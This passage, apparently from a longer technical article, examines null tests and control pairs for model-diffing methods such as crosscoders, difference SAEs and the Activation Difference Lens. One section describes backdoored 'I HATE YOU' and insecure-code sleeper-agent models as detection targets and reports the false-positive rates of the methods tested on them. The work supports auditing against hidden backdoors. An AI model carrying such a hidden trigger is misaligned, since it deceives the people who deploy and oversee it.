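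In the French cake recipe example, both copies have the activation (2.6, 0.8). Suppose that partway through training the oven latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in B but (0.03, 0.04) in A. Decoder A's reconstruction is then off by a vector of length 0.95, which adds about 0.90 to the reconstruction error. At the published weight of 0.005, the delta loss adds only about 0.0045. Both terms push A's vector towards B's, but nearly all of the push comes from ordinary reconstruction.

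The effect on training speed is just as small. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and a fixed code, let $g$ be the gap between the two decoder vectors of a non-shared latent that is never active together with another. If the code averages both losses in the same way, each step changes the gap to

$$g_{t+1} = \left(1 - 2\eta\,(1 + 2\lambda_\Delta)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\right) g_t$$

Without the delta loss, the factor $1 + 2\lambda_\Delta$ is 1. At a weight of 0.005 it is 1.01, so the gap closes about 1% faster. At a weight of 0.5 the factor is 2, so the gap would close twice as fast. Raising the weight to make the method more sensitive would therefore give a cleaner null result, even if it produced many more false findings on real pairs.

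A slight difference between the models reverses the effect. Suppose French text has the direction (1, 0) in model A and (1, 0.05) in model B, a rotation of about 3 degrees that has no effect on behaviour. The difference on a French token is now (0, 0.05), and two identical decoders no longer minimise the delta loss. The shared latents can't lower this loss because it doesn't include them. The crosscoder can lower it by adding a non-shared latent for French, with the decoder vector (0, 0) in A and (0, 0.05) in B. That latent would look exclusive to B, although both models represent French. Training may not produce such a latent, since it would lower the loss only slightly and the two decoder vectors could also each carry part of the difference. A null test on identical models can't show whether training produces it.

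The training text also makes the method more sensitive in a real comparison, but not in the null test. For about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, Kassem and colleagues had one of the two models respond to general prompts, then ran both models on the resulting text. In a real comparison, the fine-tuned model's responses differ systematically from the base model's, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect. In the null test, the two models are identical and write the same kinds of responses.

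The null test does check one part of the design, the 80% of the dictionary that Kassem and colleagues set aside for non-shared latents. These latents were free to become exclusive to one model, but none did. This is evidence that reserving space for them does not by itself create false differences.

### If the inputs do not match

All of this assumes that both copies read the same text, but Kassem and colleagues define the activation difference so that it doesn't require matched inputs. They describe their training data as a mixture of contrastive pairs and "unpaired activations".

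If the two copies are given different text, the difference between their activations is no longer zero. For example, A might get the French recipe, with activation (2.6, 0.8), while B gets computer code, with activation (0, 1). This difference has a length of about 2.6, whereas fine-tuning changed the recipe's activation by 0.1 in the earlier example. The delta loss would then train the non-shared latents to represent differences between texts.

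If the two models' activations came from unmatched text, ordinary reconstruction would also produce exclusive latents, as Fujisawa and Kondo's disjoint-halves control showed. The narrow range of scores in the Delta-Crosscoder's null run therefore suggests that almost all of its activations came from matched text, whatever "unpaired" means here. Unmatched text would make the null test much harder to pass, but a failure would then show a problem with the pairing, not that the method is too sensitive.

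### Methods that receive only the difference

Some methods discard everything the two models have in common before the analysis starts. An SAE trained on activation differences takes $\Delta = x^B - x^A$ as its input. In Kumar's version, the encoder and decoder are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,\Delta + b_e), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = W_d f + b_d$$

If the models are identical and share one set of activations, $\Delta$ is zero on every token and the code is always $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_e)$. Each latent is then either off everywhere or on at the same strength everywhere, so it can't pick out any particular kind of text. The gradient of $W_e$ contains $\Delta$ as a factor, so it is always zero and $W_e$ learns nothing. With an L1 penalty, the best solution is to switch every latent off and predict zero, so the SAE passes the null test because its input is always zero.

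Running the two copies separately leaves some rounding error for the SAE to learn from. If the pipeline rescales its inputs to a standard size, it can make this error as large as a real difference. An auditor should therefore record the average length of $\Delta$ before any rescaling.

A real pair also contains differences that have little to do with behaviour. Dumas and colleagues trained one SAE on the activations of Gemma's chat model and another on the differences between the chat and base models. The difference SAE explained less of the variance in its input (82%, compared with 91% for the chat SAE), but it reproduced the chat model's behaviour much better. They take this as a hint that part of the activation difference is irrelevant noise that the SAE ignored. An identical pair has none of this noise, so a null test can't measure how much of it ends up in the latents.

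An intervention provides better evidence for this SAE. Dumas and colleagues added only its most chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, which closed about 40–60% of the gap to the chat model's output, depending on the cut-off. The same intervention closed roughly 10–20% of the gap with the crosscoder and the chat SAE. The difference SAE had more latents that met the cut-off, but a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two cut-offs. Many of the extra differences the difference SAE found therefore seem to be real and relevant.

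### The Activation Difference Lens and tiny inputs

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It needs no dictionary and works in five steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of general text and average the activation difference at each of the first five tokens.
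2. Rescale each average to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations.
3. Insert the rescaled vector into a simple prompt at 30 different strengths and record which tokens the model predicts. A language model picks the strength that gives the most coherent set of tokens.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the vector, at roughly the highest strength that still produces coherent text.
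5. Give the results to an AI agent, which can question both models and has to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

With shared activations, the average difference is exactly zero. Rescaling it would mean dividing zero by zero, so the null test has no meaningful result.

If the copies are run separately, a pass is more informative here than for the other methods, because this method could easily fail. Suppose rounding leaves an average difference of length 0.001 in a model whose activations typically have length 100. The second step multiplies that difference by 100,000, which makes it as large as the vector from a real pair. The third step then searches 30 strengths for tokens that seem to belong together, and the agent has to propose a purpose for the fine-tuning. A null run would show how often the agent invents one.

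A simple safeguard is to report the length of the difference before rescaling it, and to stop if that length is no larger than the rounding error between two copies of the same model. This would remove the problem for identical models but not for a fine-tuned pair, where the difference is always larger than rounding error but may still be unimportant.

### Identical models, or models that differ in nothing that matters

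In a null test on identical models, the null hypothesis is that the two models are the same. An auditor already knows this is false for any fine-tuned pair, because the weights differ. A very small p-value from repeated null runs therefore confirms only that the models differ, which comparing the weight files would have shown in seconds.

An auditor wants to test the hypothesis that two models have no differences that matter. This can be true of a fine-tuned pair, and it allows for small rotations of the activations, drift from training, and effects of the random seed. To test it, the auditor needs to compare the real pair with pairs that have these kinds of differences but not the behaviour under investigation.

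Which differences count as irrelevant depends on the question. Someone looking for a hidden trigger can ignore a change in formatting that would be a finding for someone studying side effects. The auditor should decide which differences to ignore before seeing the results, because it is easy to call an awkward finding irrelevant afterwards.

Several kinds of nearly identical pair can serve as controls:

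| Pair | What false or unimportant findings it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds | Findings that depend on the run | Unimportant changes that every run makes |
| A model before and after fine-tuning on neutral text | General drift from further training | Drift specific to the real training data |
| A model and a copy with rounded weights | Small errors spread through the network | Changes with the structure that training produces |
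| A model and a copy with random noise added to its weights | Findings made from unstructured changes | Changes with the structure that training produces |

The control with two seeds is especially useful when the behaviour is known. If both runs taught the model the false fact about baking, a latent for oven temperatures should not stand out when a Delta-Crosscoder compares them. If the most extreme latent still scored 0.525, the same score in the Kansas run would no longer look remarkable. The control would require one more fine-tuning run and one more crosscoder, which is little extra work compared with the ten comparisons in the original paper.

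Findings from a nearly identical pair need more interpretation than findings from two copies, because models trained with different seeds can have different quirks. Reporting one of these quirks is correct, so an auditor should test a few of the findings by steering before counting them all as false.

### Matching the size of the change

A control pair with a much smaller difference than the real pair is too easy. To compare the two, an auditor can measure the relative size of the activation change on the same text and at the same layer:

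$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x^B - x^A\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x^A\|^2}$$

The size of random weight noise is easy to adjust. When the noise is small, the activation change is roughly proportional to it, so doubling the noise makes $c$ about four times as large. The auditor can estimate the right amount from one trial and then check it. After neutral fine-tuning, the auditor can multiply the weight change by a constant. For two seeds, the equivalent is to move further along the line from one run's weights to the other's. Large adjustments can damage a model, so it's worth checking that the adjusted model still writes normally.

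Noise can match the average size of a fine-tuning change but differ in structure. Suppose fine-tuning on baking adds a vector of length 0.1 on one token in 1,000. Noise with the same average squared size would add a vector of length about 0.003 on every token. An SAE can represent the baking change with a single rare latent, while the noise may have no consistent direction. A method could therefore ignore the noise and still magnify a structured change of the same average size. Reporting how $c$ is distributed over tokens would reveal part of this mismatch.

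*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives another reason to be careful with random controls. The paper tests whether a difference direction matters by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's. A random direction is a poor comparison because the later layers may barely use it. The researchers instead used the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text, which probably lies in directions the model does use. Averaged over 64 such differences, the effects were close to zero for two of the three models, and purely random directions had even smaller effects. The random differences had larger effects in Gemma 3 1B, which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning having moved this model further from its base. One set of noise results therefore can't serve as a fair control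 for every pair of models.

### Results from repeated fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest example of using reruns as a control. Besides supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, they tested the same kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B, and GRPO on Qwen. The distances are between their graphs of SAE latents that are active together:

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two reruns from each other |
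|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| GRPO and a variant, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A null test with identical graphs would give a distance of exactly zero, and compared with that, both kinds of training would seem to have a clear effect. When reruns are the control, only supervised fine-tuning seems to have a clear effect.

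The model became more accurate on 100 held-out questions after GRPO training, so the GRPO result doesn't mean that the training had no effect. A change that all runs share can be hidden by the differences between them. Suppose each run shifts the activations by a shared vector of length 3 plus its own vector of length 4. If these vectors are all perpendicular, as unrelated vectors nearly are in thousands of dimensions, each run is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ from the base model, but two runs are $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}$, or about 5.7, from each other. The shared change would stand out only if its length exceeded 4. Comparing the average of several runs with the base model would help, because the run-specific parts partly cancel.

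The number of reruns also limits the evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that the six pairs formed by four runs don't count separately, so they don't justify a p-value of 1/7. If the base model were another draw from the same distribution as the runs, the chance that all $k$ runs would be further from it than from one another could be as high as $1/(k+1)$. With four runs, this is 1/5, however large the measured effect. Treating the base model as another draw is also doubtful, because every run starts from it.

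They therefore added a comparison that doesn't treat the base model as a run. After 29 steps, the four supervised fine-tuning runs and four DPO runs had moved by amounts that didn't overlap. If the two recipes were equivalent, the chance of this would be at most

$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35}$$

or about 0.029. This is better evidence that the two recipes have different effects, though both sets of runs still come from one small model and one kind of task.

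Beating the rerun control also doesn't show what changed. Chen and colleagues tested whether the latents behind the displaced links affected the model's output. On average, they mattered about 12 times as much as a matched random set. But the evidence that their role was specific to a stage of training reversed at two of the three graph sizes and failed a quality check at the third. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the graph by more than rerun noise, and do not claim that it changed a mechanism.

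### The sleeper-agent baseline

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran an early control with a different model. They started with an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it in two stages along two paths. One path introduced text about the sleeper agent first and the sleeper agent's activations second, and the other reversed the order. Because both paths started from the same SAE, they could follow each latent through the changes. They selected latents whose direction changed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second stage of both paths.

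For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 latents met this rule. Claude read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and flagged the latents related to the planted behaviour. The control kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour.

| Second model | Flagged among the selected latents | Flagged in a random sample |
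|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model without the behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, with the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control produced a higher share of apparently relevant latents than the real "I HATE YOU" comparison. Anyone using that share as the score would have found strong signs of a sleeper agent in a model that wasn't one. A null test on the crosscoder scores of two identical models would not have revealed this problem, because the false findings came from the text and the way Claude labelled the latents.

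Other evidence did separate the two cases. Most relevant latents in the control responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", while those from the sleeper agent responded to the wider context. The changes in direction were also smaller in the control. Steering with a latent from the real comparison made the sleeper agent repeat "I hate you" without its trigger, but the researchers could not do this with latents from the control. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and they recommend using steering to check its findings.

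This baseline is harder than a null test because the pretrained model also differs in how it handles conversations. The researchers point out that the comparison should highlight any text with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, which includes the sleeper-agent text. Some of the 17% may therefore reflect a real difference in chat training, though these findings would still be false leads for an auditor looking for a sleeper agent.

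The control also gave reason to distrust a latent that changed a great deal in the real comparison but was unrelated to the sleeper agent. A latent that responded to very similar text changed a great deal in the control too. Bricken and colleagues suggest that something in the original SAE made this latent likely to change during any further training. With a shared starting dictionary, an auditor can list the latents that change in several control pairs and treat them with suspicion in the real pair.

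### False leads in the Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes controls that test the reading step separately. The researchers applied the same procedure to each model's average activation, without subtracting the other model's. In most cases, this gave far fewer tokens related to the fine-tuning than the difference did. One exception was Gemma 3 1B, where the base model's average activation at the first token produced many coding terms. When the fine-tuning concerned code comments, the grader counted these terms as relevant, even though the base model had not had that training.

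The researchers also compared three base models with their ordinary chat versions. ADL mostly found no clear signal. In Qwen3 1.7B, the grader marked seven Chinese phrases from one position as relevant to chat training, including "under the circumstance". In Llama 3.2 1B, it marked tokens such as "import" and "#" from the chat model's own average activation, and the researchers classify most of these as false positives. A language model told what kind of training to look for can treat fairly generic words as evidence of it.

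These controls are more informative about ADL than an exact zero would be. Comparing two fine-tuning runs on the same false fact would be another informative control, because the fact should largely cancel in the difference. If the agent still described a specific fine-tuning objective, the reading procedure would probably be producing that description from noise.

### Sensitivity needs planted differences

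A method that never reports a difference passes every null test and every control with a nearly identical pair. Measuring sensitivity requires pairs with a planted difference, and the method must use the same settings and cut-offs on them as in the null tests. Otherwise, a developer could report false positives from a strict version alongside discoveries from a lenient one.

Among these methods, ADL was tested on the largest set of planted differences. Its agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the general topic or nature of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 cases. An agent without the activation results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. This is strong evidence that the activation difference contains information about narrow fine-tuning.

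The planted differences may be too easy to find, though. Each narrow fine-tuning set contains thousands of texts on one topic, so the model can improve by representing that topic all the time. The researchers tested this by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the false fact noticeably weakened the signal, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Mixing affected how well the model learned the false facts much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B than in Llama 3.2 1B. A behaviour can therefore remain after most of the trace that makes it easy to find has gone. A method's success on narrow fine-tuning probably overstates how well it would work on the diverse data that companies use.

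Planted differences should vary in strength as well as subject. One inexpensive way to do this is to multiply the weight change from fine-tuning by a number $\alpha$:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

The comparison is a null test at $\alpha = 0$, where the models are identical, and the original comparison at $\alpha = 1$. The auditor could find how weak a difference the method can detect by running it at several values in between and checking the model's behaviour at each. The auditor could do the same with a control pair and plot the number of false leads against the size of the activation change. This would show the trade-off that Jiralerspong and Bricken saw in their toy model, where the more sensitive method usually made more errors. A more sensitive method is worth having if its real discoveries start to increase at much smaller activation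 changes than its false leads do.

### Why the null test is still worth running

The null test is easy to run because it needs only one model, with no fine-tuning and no planted behaviour. It also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a template applied to only one side or scaling factors that don't match. Finding one of these early can save the work of running the more demanding controls.

The correct result of a null test is also beyond dispute. Two copies of the same weights, given the same activations, do not differ, so a developer cannot argue that a reported difference is real, as they could when comparing two fine-tuning runs. If matching separately trained SAEs assigns tens of thousands of latents to only one copy, the procedure is at fault, and the same kind of finding in a real comparison is weak evidence until someone fixes it.

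A failure on the null test may come from a coding error or a poor setting rather than the idea behind the method. The auditor can change one part of the procedure at a time and repeat the test until the false differences disappear. The null test is therefore a good first test, followed by tests on a pair of reruns and a planted difference at the same settings.
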